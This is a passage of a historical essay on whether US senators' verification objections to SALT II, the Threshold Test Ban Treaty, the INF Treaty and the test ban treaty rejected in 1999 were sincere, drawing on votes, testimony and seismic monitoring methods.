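Garn's speech at Hillsdale shows that a senator could sincerely worry about cheating and also have other objections strong enough to decide his vote. He spent the first part on American defence budgets and ageing bombers and missiles, then attacked the treaty's terms. Carter had first asked Moscow to keep no more than 150 of its SS-18s, heavy missiles that could carry ten warheads each. The treaty would instead allow all 308 that Moscow wanted, while allowing the United States no heavy missiles. It also did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber towards its ceilings, because Moscow promised not to use it against the United States. Garn, who had flown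 with the Air Force Reserve for 20 years, said the Backfire could reach 80 per cent of the country without refuelling if it landed somewhere like Cuba.

Garn also objected to the 600-kilometre limit on cruise missiles launched from the ground or from ships and submarines. Both countries accepted the same limit, but he argued that geography made it unfair. Soviet missiles with that range could threaten half the American population from the sea, while American ones could reach only 2 to 5 per cent of the Soviet Union.

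He turned to verification only after all this, though he called it "even more critical". He wanted on-site inspection so that Americans could "kick the tires", and accused the administration of lying about substitutes for the Iranian posts. Yet he also promised to help the administration replace the posts, and was careful to say that the treaty was unverifiable "at this time", which suggests that he wanted more than a lasting reason to complain.

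But Garn never said that he would vote for the treaty if Carter restored the monitoring. Before the treaty was finished, he said that the parts already agreed contained plenty of flaws serious enough to defeat it. He considered both fair terms and good verification necessary, so fixing one would not have been enough. He had liked most of the proposal for deeper cuts that Carter took to Moscow in March 1977, which suggests that different terms might have won him over. But the Soviets had already rejected that proposal when he praised it, so he took little risk in doing so.

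Some of his objections about verification would have been hard to meet in any case. He said that the Soviet word had "never been worth anything" and that Americans would not find the successful cases of Soviet concealment. No monitoring could have answered the second objection, which is close to the sceptics' slogan.

Henry Jackson, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, was known for pressing negotiators on verification, but by 1979 he objected to the treaty as a whole. TIME's *Signed And Sealed* quotes him as saying that the United States "would be better off with no agreement than this one". That summer, he and the Maine Republican William Cohen demanded the messages between the negotiators and the Joint Chiefs, which would show what advice the chiefs had given about the treaty.

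To win Jackson over, the administration put several of his recommendations into the March 1977 proposal, sent Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to meet his subcommittee regularly, and kept Edward Rowny, the general he favoured, on the negotiating team. Platt thought that none of this helped ratification and that the 1977 proposal hurt it, because critics compared every later, weaker version with it. But Moscow had rejected the terms Jackson wanted, so his continued opposition doesn't show that he would have refused any treaty. It suggests that he wanted different limits in return for his vote, which he never offered for better monitoring alone.

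We have less evidence about John Tower, a Texas Republican. In April he complained that the Soviets could keep improving their weapons and overcome America's technological lead. This is an objection to what the treaty permitted, since the Soviets could have made those improvements legally even with American inspectors present.

Paul Nitze had no vote in the Senate, but he had helped negotiate SALT I and was among SALT II's most influential critics. He argued that the treaty limited the wrong things, set its limits too high for effective arms control, and defined its terms imprecisely. In July 1979 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the imprecise definitions left no solid basis for judging compliance. This was a verification objection of a sort, but the remedy was better drafting, because satellite monitoring cannot resolve what a vague word means. Even with better drafting, he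 would still have objected to the level and choice of limits. He could support an imperfectly verified treaty, as his later testimony for Reagan's missile treaty shows.

Kupperman, who belonged to the same committee as Nitze, thought the treaty was strategically and politically bad, and wrote that a bad agreement would still be bad if it were "wholly verifiable". He then spent most of his article arguing that the treaty could not be verified. Bennett accused the treaty's opponents of exploiting a technical issue by frightening the public. Kupperman's article is a fair example of this, although he told readers at the start that verification was not his main objection.

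### Howard Baker

Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader, could have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him. He told reporters in April 1979 that he was "leaning against" the treaty and that nobody could legitimately say it was verifiable. At about the same time he offered to act as an "honest broker" between the White House and moderate senators who disliked the emerging treaty but might support an improved one. The White House turned him down.

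The offer suggests that Baker's vote was open, but he had strong political reasons to vote no. He wanted to run for president in 1980 and had already angered conservatives by supporting Carter's treaties to hand over the Panama Canal. A second unpopular vote for a Carter treaty would have hurt him further. Carter had made things worse by campaigning for Baker's 1978 Senate opponent, who attacked Baker over the canal. In October Byrd complained that Republican presidential candidates were turning SALT into a partisan issue, and Guidry thought Byrd meant Baker.

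Platt thought it conceivable that Baker would have opposed the treaty under any circumstances, but pointed out that the administration never fairly tested this. It could have done so by accepting his offer. If Baker had then named specific improvements and supported the treaty once he got them, his complaint would look sincere. If he had kept adding demands, it would seem more likely that he was protecting his candidacy. His April remark about verification doesn't settle the question, because he could have made it whether or not he was sincere.

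### The two committees and the range of arguments

Biden predicted in TIME's *Spies in the Sky* that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and on the Senate floor. He was only partly right, since the committee rejected Glenn's amendments and its last big dispute was about the Backfire bomber. After going through the text line by line, the committee sent the treaty to the Senate in November, reportedly by nine votes to six. Its report, *Salt II Treaty* (1979), came out on 19 November with supplemental and minority views.

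The Armed Services Committee was more hostile. Its members in 1977 included Jackson, Tower, Goldwater and Garn. *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (Kaiser, 1979) describes a July hearing at which critics pressed the defense secretary about "imbalances and omissions" in the treaty and suggested that it was unfair to the United States. Rowny had by then retired and testified against the treaty. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he says the committee's later report listed more than a dozen serious errors that had to be corrected before the members would vote for the treaty.

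Rowny was an opponent recalling a fight his side had won, but his description fits the July hearing. Negotiators would have to fix most "errors" in a treaty. Some of these errors may have concerned verification, such as a loose rule on encryption. But a committee worried mainly about the Iranian posts could have asked the administration for new equipment without changing the treaty.

The Heritage Foundation's 1979 paper, which set quotations for and against the treaty side by side, sorted the debate into 15 disputed claims: six political, one economic and eight military. Only the last of the military claims was about verification. The others concerned such things as relations with Moscow, the cost of weapons, Soviet momentum and the security of America's allies. This shows that a conservative organisation trying to lay out the best reasons on each side saw verification as one objection among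 many. The count is rough, and it doesn't measure how often senators used each argument or how much they cared about it.

Liberals had their own complaints. Edmund Muskie of Maine worried about the build-up the treaty would permit, and Platt names George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire among the senators who might have been expected to support it but came to doubt its value. Carter's officials had presented the treaty as a small step towards a better one, which encouraged people on both sides to dwell on its faults. Garn could agree with some liberals that it did too little, and he said in a televised debate that it legalised a new arms race. *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (The Press, 1979) quotes his complaint that the government had promised to fix the first treaty's faults in the second and was now promising to fix the second's in a third.

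### Africa, Cuba and Afghanistan

Garn insisted that Soviet conduct in Africa and Southeast Asia and the use of Cuban forces as proxies belonged in the SALT debate. He called it irresponsible to judge the treaty by its provisions alone. Many of the treaty's critics thought similarly. According to the Heritage Foundation, opponents assumed that détente was a temporary Soviet tactic for getting benefits from the West, and that Moscow did not share the American interest in limiting strategic weapons.

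This makes hostility to détente a plausible motive, but Garn's own argument was more specific. He believed that the treaty would give Moscow nuclear superiority, which would let it act more boldly elsewhere without fighting a nuclear war. On this view, Soviet behaviour in Africa was evidence of how Moscow would use the military advantage the treaty allowed. Daniel Graham made the same argument to senators. Oyos's history of Carter's arms control policy says that critics saw SALT II as part of a general decline in American power and feared the political consequences. Their objections to détente and to the treaty's limits were therefore closely connected.

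Two events in late 1979 might seem to separate concerns about monitoring from other objections to SALT II. In September, the revelation of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba damaged the treaty's chances for a time. In December, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made ratification politically impossible. The invasion did not reduce the ability of American satellites to count missile silos, so it should not have changed the position of any senator who cared only about the technical quality of monitoring.

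But a senator who now thought Moscow more likely to cheat could sincerely decide that the same satellites were no longer good enough. The late discovery of a brigade so close to Florida could also have shaken confidence in American intelligence. Krass argued in his study for SIPRI that attitudes to verification are far more likely to follow political changes than to cause them. The events of autumn 1979 fit his view, but they don't show how many senators had come to think cheating more likely and how many were punishing Moscow.

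Public support for the treaty had fallen before either event could explain much of the decline. In NBC News and Associated Press polls, it dropped from 72 per cent in April to 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September. During the same months, several senators became more confident about verification. Platt attributes the fall in support partly to a belief that the treaty would confirm or speed up a Soviet military advantage. By October, 49 per cent of Americans in an ABC News and Harris survey thought that the United States needed to be stronger than the Soviet Union, while 43 per cent preferred equality. A treaty with equal ceilings would have disappointed the larger group however well it could be verified.

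Opposition to Carter's approach also predated these events. In early 1977, before there was a treaty to verify, 40 senators voted against his nomination of Paul Warnke as chief negotiator. Critics thought Warnke would not be tough enough with Moscow. Opponents would need 34 votes to block a treaty. Two years later, however, Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted only 30 senators who opposed SALT II or were likely to, so the Warnke vote is a loose guide to how senators would have voted on the treaty.

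### Why Reagan kept to a treaty he had condemned

Ronald Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign, as Holmes (1985) recalled in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, a Heritage Foundation paper. Yet his administration kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

One interpretation is that the campaign against the treaty was driven by opposition to Carter. The limits and most of the verification arrangements were the same in 1981 as in 1979, but a Republican president now found them tolerable. If the treaty had been a serious danger, he should have dropped it at once.

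There are at least two less cynical explanations. One is that observing the limits initially required very little of the United States, which had about 2,240 launchers in 1979, just under the final ceiling of 2,250. Another is that the limits restrained the Soviets, who had to dismantle about 250 launchers. Vance had estimated that without a treaty they could have 3,000 by 1985. Critics had disputed such forecasts, but a new administration that was still building up its own forces might reasonably have been unwilling to risk a Soviet buildup on that scale.

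An informal policy is also easier to leave than a ratified treaty. Reagan could abandon the limits whenever Soviet conduct or American weapons programmes gave him a reason. Someone who doubted that the United States would respond firmly to violations could therefore sincerely reject a binding treaty but accept the same limits as an informal policy.

When Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, he repeated some of the verification complaints of 1979. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he cited Soviet encryption of missile test data, along with a second new type of intercontinental missile and more delivery vehicles than the treaty allowed. The encryption complaint had lasted more than six years after the ratification fight, which is some evidence that people in Washington cared about it for its own sake. It was also a convenient justification for a government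 that wanted to be free of the limits. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985.

Reagan's policy is weak evidence about individual senators. He never asked them to ratify the treaty, so Garn, Jackson and Baker did not have to say whether they would accept it from him after refusing it from Carter. Tolerating an informal policy of one's own president is much easier than voting for a treaty.

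### Which votes better monitoring could have won

Glenn's objection was probably sincere, and he would probably have voted for the treaty if the lost monitoring had been restored and he trusted the official assessment of it. Biden's and Exon's conclusions are further evidence that some senators took verification seriously and could decide the question in the treaty's favour. Those conclusions also deprived opponents of an argument to use with undecided colleagues.

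No improvement in verification would have won Goldwater's support for SALT II. The same is very probably true of Garn and Jackson, and of Tower as far as his one recorded complaint shows. Any complaints these senators made about verification would therefore count as stand-ins for other objections. Critics also imply that the senators hid their real reasons, but Garn and Jackson attacked the treaty's terms openly, and Garn seems to have believed what he said about cheating. All four might still have voted for a treaty with different limits.

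Nunn's condition for supporting the treaty was military spending, so better monitoring would not have won him over. The liberal doubters wanted deeper arms cuts. Baker's motives remain unclear, since his presidential ambitions suggest his objections were political but his offer to mediate suggests they were sincere.

Whether Glenn and senators like him could have saved the treaty depends on how close it was to 67 votes. In April, Cranston counted 50 senators for the treaty or leaning towards it, 30 against or likely to be against, and 20 undecided. Carter needed 17 of the undecided senators, and the opponents needed four. A Senate source told Guidry in late October that the outcome was too close to call. If so, a few senators whose only remaining doubt was monitoring could have decided it. Rowny estimated that the treaty had about 55 votes by the end of the year, which would have left Carter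 12 short. To close that gap, he would have needed senators like Nunn as well as those like Glenn, and would have had to offer new weapons in addition to new listening posts.

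## What happened when verification demands were met?

We can't know whether restored monitoring would have won John Glenn's vote for SALT II, because he never got the chance to show it. But with two other Cold War treaties, Moscow eventually accepted the kind of inspection that American critics had demanded, so we can see whether their opposition ended. The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests, in 1990, sixteen years after Nixon signed it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and the Senate approved it less than six months after Reagan signed it in December 1987.

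### A limit both countries already observed

The threshold treaty limited each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Verification had little to do with the choice of that limit. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after he learned that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The treaty also did not take effect until April 1976, giving both countries almost two years to test larger warheads first.

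Both governments said they observed the limit, but neither ratified the treaty. Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted to end all testing. Supporters of a complete ban feared that opponents would use a ratification debate to attach conditions that blocked one. Reagan opposed further limits on testing and refused to ratify the treaty until Moscow agreed to better verification. Some senators agreed with him that the United States could not measure Soviet explosions with enough confidence.

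### Measuring a Soviet test from abroad

Seismic stations all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The hard part is telling 150 kilotons from 200. Analysts start with P waves, the compression waves that usually reach a station first, and calculate a magnitude:

$$m_b = \log(A_{max}/T) + C$$

Here A<sub>max</sub> is the largest wave amplitude in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one wave cycle, and C corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and convert the average magnitude M into a yield q, in kilotons, with a second formula:

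$$M = A + B\log q + \text{bias correction}$$

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The American values are secret, but analysts derived them from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

Without a correction, a formula based on Nevada tests makes Soviet tests look too big. The Soviets did much of their testing in Kazakhstan, where a bomb produces stronger seismic waves than the same bomb in Nevada, because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs a lot of the energy. American scientists had seen this error with one of their own bombs. The Nevada formula put LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton device they exploded on an Alaskan island in 1965, at 300 kilotons. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large one in yield. If B were 0.8 (an invented value), an error of 0.46 in magnitude would turn 80 kilotons into 300.

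When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the government's repeated charges, between 1981 and 1990, that the Soviets had probably broken the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), writing in *Physics Today*, likewise traced the incorrect charges to a failure to account properly for the geology. Even with the best correction, a few estimates exceeded 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce.

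The treaty already contained a partial remedy. Once it was in force, each country would give the other the yields of two past tests from each testing area, which would let analysts calibrate their formulas. Washington refused to ratify until the measurements improved, which delayed an exchange that would have helped improve them. The two governments did not exchange the data until 1988.

### What "a factor of 2" meant

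Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95 per cent of repeated measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the testing negotiations, told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, "twice the legal limit". Dewey went further and wrote that the United States could detect a violation only if a test exceeded the limit by 100 per cent or more.

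Barker's range was roughly right for a single reading, but it was a mistake to treat the whole range as room for cheating, because a Soviet planner could not choose which way the error would go. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading as 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of reading as 600 or more. The next table extends the calculation to other yields, assuming that the errors are random and the analysts' bias correction is right.

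| Actual yield | Chance that one test reads 150 kilotons or less | Chance that three tests in a row do |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 12.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 21% | 0.9% |
| 250 kilotons | 7% | 0.04% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 0.002% |

A country could run one test slightly over the limit without being caught, but not a programme of large ones. The first row also shows that a country that always tested at exactly 150 kilotons would look like a violator half the time.

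A better argument for the sceptics was that an error in the bias correction would make every reading wrong in the same direction, and repeated tests would not reveal it. That was a good reason to want calibration data or on-site measurements.

Analysts could also have reduced the random error by combining P waves with other kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

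$$F = e^{\ln K/\sqrt{Z}}$$

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Officials kept telling policymakers that the uncertainty was a factor of 2 because the government had not formally adopted combined measurements.

### A cable next to the bomb

Reagan wanted to rebuild the treaty's verification around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

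*Test ban compliance*, a 1987 article in *Science*, argued that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough for effective verification, and so accepted the case for a method like CORRTEX. The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. At that accuracy, it would normally measure a 150-kiloton test as between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

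But CORRTEX was less direct than its supporters claimed. Like seismology, it infers the yield from the movement of the ground, and its estimate depends heavily on how engineers place the cable. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the time window analysts choose. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, averaging the readings over 4.5 milliseconds gave 110 kilotons, while a narrower window gave 60. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

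CORRTEX also works only if the host country announces a test and lets inspectors drill beside it. It can check the size of a declared explosion but can't find a secret one, so it would be useless for monitoring a complete ban.

In 1988 the two countries tried CORRTEX together. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch the Americans measure a US nuclear test, and the *Washington Post* reported that the CORRTEX cables had shown a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a yield of 140 kilotons from Soviet seismographs, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable.

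The reading was within CORRTEX's expected error, so it doesn't show that the United States cheated or that the method failed. But American officials readily allowed for measurement error when it affected their own test, after years of treating high readings of Soviet tests as probable violations. In their defence, some of the Soviet readings were much further over the limit.

### Was the dispute about verification or about continued testing?

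Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle was the government's unwillingness to stop testing new weapons. They cite Frank Gaffney, who had been responsible for nuclear arms control policy at the Pentagon. Soon after leaving in 1988, he wrote that some officials saw "virtues" in the "inherent limitations" of CORRTEX, a technique that could not monitor a complete test ban. These officials hoped to slow the movement towards such a ban, which would be easier to resist the more time negotiators spent on CORRTEX. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

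Gaffney thought a test ban would harm American security, so he had no obvious reason to invent a motive that made his own side look bad. His account is strong evidence that some officials used the verification talks to delay a complete ban. It doesn't show that the same officials were secretly satisfied with the monitoring of the 150-kiloton limit.

The US government's response to a proposal for collecting more data also raises doubts about its sincerity. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the idea, while Barker complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests. A year later the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve "no practical purpose", and in the same hearing record complained of inadequate data. Officials worried mainly about the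 accuracy of seismology should have welcomed the stations.

Turning down better monitoring is not always a sign of bad faith, though. In 1979 Carter's negotiators proposed an American monitoring station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted, but the negotiators then withdrew the proposal because of export controls that followed the invasion of Afghanistan. Carter wanted a complete ban, so he had no interest in delaying one.

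Van der Vink and Paine both worked for organisations with a stake in the argument. Van der Vink was at IRIS, a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Paine was at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had run its own stations near the Soviet test site and sued to make the US government release test data. They criticised the government for letting institutions that opposed further limits judge whether limits could be verified, but their employers stood to gain if seismology was vindicated. Their technical case is more reliable than their account of motives, because it agrees with the congressional study and the Air Force panel.

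The administration did have a case. Barker pointed out that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads in the 500-kiloton range, smaller than those of 1974, so an illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons would be more useful to Moscow than before. Nixon's and Ford's officials had accepted the same measurement error because they thought the occasional oversized test would bring little military advantage. William Burns, who directed the arms control agency, made a weaker argument, which treated the lack of proof that the Soviets were complying as evidence that they were not. He told Congress in 1988 that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that this was why it called violations likely.

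*A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (Green 1984), written for the Heritage Foundation, makes the best case that the Soviets cheated. Green noted that yield estimates for explosions at one site all share the same bias, so analysts can compare them with each other even if the absolute numbers are doubtful. Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. Either the later tests broke the treaty's limit, or the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half of it, which Green found incredible. He added that the Soviets would hardly have deployed their new missiles without testing the large warheads they carried.

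The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later answered that last point, telling senators that he normally assumed the Soviets had done their high-yield tests before April 1976, as the Americans had. The doubling is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show which of Green's two possibilities is true.

Green also said that ratification would harm American security even if Moscow accepted effective verification, because the United States needed to test bigger weapons for use against hardened Soviet targets. By his own account, no improvement in verification would have won him over. He also seems to have believed the charge of cheating.

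### Why everyone could vote yes in 1990

The two governments signed new verification protocols in 1990. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, Panofsky judged that the protocols met the standard of adequate or effective verification, although carrying them out would cost a significant fraction of the price of a nuclear test. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September.

This seems to clearly pass the remedy test. Senators had said they could not trust the measurements, and after Moscow agreed to on-site measurement, no senator voted against ratification. The government had also softened its charges of Soviet violations as it got better data. In its February 1990 report, the administration no longer called violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested them.

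But a senator who cared only about protecting nuclear testing could have voted the same way. The United States had observed the limit for 14 years and carried out about 220 tests under it. More accurate missiles had made very large warheads less important, so ratification meant giving up almost nothing more. President George H. W. Bush had also told the Senate that he would not consider further limits until the new protocols had been implemented for a period, whose length he did not specify. Approving the treaty therefore did not bring a complete ban any closer.

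The Senate's resolution also offered something to supporters of a complete ban. Hafemeister's *Summing Up* quotes it as giving the United States a "special responsibility" to pursue further limits, including a verifiable comprehensive ban. Senate leaders had agreed beforehand that nobody would offer amendments, so no vote on the details separated senators who wanted better measurements from those who wanted more tests. Better relations with Moscow had also given senators less reason to fear cheating.

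Reactions to tighter limits after the protocols were in place are more informative. In July 1992 Bush offered to hold no more than six tests a year. Van der Vink and Paine describe this as an attempt to head off stronger legislation. Congress imposed a temporary halt on testing that September. Better verification had not persuaded the administration to support a complete ban, and senators did not have to vote on a treaty banning all tests until 1999.

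### Washington asks for inspection almost anywhere

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its main target on the Soviet side was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO had insisted on effective verification since 1979, according to an overview of the talks that Staples (1988) circulated for the arms control agency. It had good reason to, because the SS-20 was hard to track. Dewey explained that American satellites photographed missile canisters and garages, not the missiles themselves, and that in 1986 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not locate 36 of the launchers.

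The Soviets accepted intrusive inspection in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records from both governments, says that in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was prepared to accept.

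The American demand included "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. TIME reported that some hard-liners had seen these inspections as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement. When it seemed the Soviets might accept, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

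In late August 1987 the United States dropped a proposal to station inspectors permanently at missile factories and asked for far fewer surprise inspections. American officials gave two reasons for the change in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide instead of keeping 100 warheads on each side, and a total ban is easier to police. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also worried that Soviet inspectors would use their visits to steal unrelated technology.

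The first reason was sound. A single missile proves a violation of a total ban, whereas under a limit of 100 warheads, an inspector who found a missile would have to establish whether it was permitted. Even Dewey, who doubted that the treaty could be verified with confidence, agreed that a total ban was more manageable.

But the change in the terms doesn't explain why the FBI and CIA became alarmed. They worried that inspection would harm the United States, a concern nobody had taken seriously while Soviet refusal seemed certain. That worry could be sincere, but the hard-liners who had counted on a refusal were using the demand for inspection as a stand-in for other objections, and they lost it when the Soviets accepted. The United States also resisted inspection in the talks on long-range weapons. At the Washington summit in December, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev offered on-site inspections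 to count the bombs on each bomber, and Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

The final treaty allowed inspections only at specified locations, though these were still far more intrusive than anything in SALT II. Dewey had thought it "extremely doubtful" that the Soviets would ever permit inspection comparable to what Washington had proposed, but inspectors made more than 230 visits in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

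### The 93 to 5 vote

Conservatives complained about the retreat. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation said the new arrangements did not guarantee that the Soviets wouldn't cheat. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who usually supported the White House, predicted "a hue and cry for stronger verification measures".

Opposition to the INF Treaty never became large enough to threaten it. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, according to Voteview, a database of votes in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow* lists the opponents as the Republicans Jesse Helms, Steve Symms, Gordon Humphrey and Malcolm Wallop and the Democrat Ernest Hollings. Joseph Biden and John Glenn did not vote. Glenn's vote would have been especially informative after his struggle over SALT II.

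The opponents' proposals give a better idea of what bothered senators. The Senate voted some down and tabled others, killing them without a direct vote.

| Sponsor and proposal | Votes on the sponsor's side | Votes against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallop: ban other missile stages that look like, or could replace, those of banned missiles | 26 | 68 | Voteview |
| Helms: wait until the president certifies Soviet data on the SS-20 | 13 | 81 | Voteview |
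| Helms: allow withdrawal if either side gives false information | 9 | 89 | Voteview |
| Symms: wait until the president certifies Soviet compliance with SALT II | 8 | 89 | Voteview |
| Hollings: exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads | 28 | 69 | Los Angeles Times |
| Humphrey: wait until NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | 8 | 73 | Voteview |
| Humphrey: wait for a treaty cutting long-range weapons | 5 | 81 | Voteview |

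Wallop's proposal concerned a real gap, since the SS-20 resembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Twenty-six senators supported it. Only five senators voted against the treaty and two were absent, so at least 19 of the 26 went on to vote for the treaty without the change. They may have wanted tighter verification, but they did not make it a condition of their support.

Hollings did slightly better with a proposal to exempt conventionally armed cruise missiles, which would have made verification harder. Negotiators had included those missiles partly because a treaty that covered only nuclear ones would be difficult to verify. So 28 senators were willing to accept a less verifiable treaty to keep a weapon they wanted.

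Helms looks like an unconditional opponent. He had prepared more than 30 changes for the committee stage, and on the first full day of floor debate he argued that the treaty was invalid because Gorbachev had no authority to sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *Helms' Bid to Nullify INF Pact Is Blocked* (1988) reports that he lost by 91 votes to 6. Better inspection would not have answered that objection or Humphrey's objection about NATO's supplies.

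### Inspection, or Reagan?

The INF Treaty had both on-site inspection and the backing of a popular conservative president, and SALT II had neither, so the vote alone can't show which mattered more to Republicans. Politicians at the time thought the president's party mattered. On the ride to the airport with Gorbachev after the Washington summit, Vice President Bush argued that a Republican like himself could get deals with Moscow done better than a Democrat. Bush wanted to be president and had an interest in saying so, but research on hawkish presidents and treaty votes has also taken the idea seriously.

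The terms were also unusually attractive to the United States, since the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, called the treaty "not a substantively significant" one and valued it mainly as a foundation for deeper cuts. Senators could therefore accept weaker monitoring than they would want for a treaty that required the United States to give up more.

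The most prominent critics outside the Senate were not mainly worried about inspection either. Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, complained that the treaty would remove nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviets with far larger conventional forces. Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Weinberger as defense secretary, told Akhromeev that Congress would reject any treaty on long-range weapons, "regardless of how great it was", if people thought it undermined Reagan's missile defence programme. Carlucci was bargaining and may have exaggerated, but better inspection could not have met the objection he described.

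Hatch criticised the administration for asking for too little inspection, then voted for a treaty with less than Washington had first demanded. This suggests that the amount of inspection did not decide his vote. The final details might have satisfied him, or he might have been reluctant to oppose Reagan.

Jake Garn also voted yes. In 1979 he had said that he wanted fair terms and inspectors on Soviet soil, and the INF Treaty had both, so his vote is consistent with what he said then, but equally with loyalty to a Republican president. Many senators dropped their requests for tighter checks and voted yes anyway, so Reagan's support and the favourable terms probably contributed more to the large majority than the details of inspection did. Some inspection may still have been necessary, because Reagan had attacked SALT II for its weak verification, and conservatives like Garn would have found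 it awkward to accept a treaty from him that relied on satellites alone.

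## What drove the verification objections to the test ban in 1999?

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was much stricter than the 150-kiloton limit the Senate had approved in 1990. The United States had not tested since 1992, but the treaty would have made that pause permanent, and American analysts would have had to look for explosions far smaller than 150 kilotons. Monitoring was therefore a harder technical problem than in 1990, which gave senators who doubted it a stronger argument. Those who wanted to keep the option of testing also had much more to lose.

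### How the treaty reached the floor

Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and amendments to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to ask for hearings. Helms answered one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, by suggesting that he write to the president about the Kyoto Protocol. In September Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the test ban treaty came to the floor.

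The Arizona Republican Jon Kyl had meanwhile been quietly collecting votes against the treaty, with help from James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Kyl said he had 34 by 14 September, enough to block it, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, an account by Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups that supported ratification. By the end of the month Kyl had 42. The Democrats, who knew nothing about his count, were planning a non-binding resolution that called for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000.

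Trent Lott, the majority leader, warned Dorgan in early September that this was "a dangerous time to rush to judgment". At the end of the month he offered the Democrats a vote with six days' notice and ten hours of debate. They bargained for a little more time and accepted on 1 October. The deal bypassed Helms's committee and let each party's leader propose only one amendment.

The limit on amendments mattered because bargaining over conditions had saved an earlier treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander (1999) recall in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* that the Clinton administration negotiated nearly 30 conditions with Republican senators to get the Chemical Weapons Convention approved in 1997. Under the October 1999 terms, a senator with a specific worry about cheating had almost no chance to get it addressed. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against.

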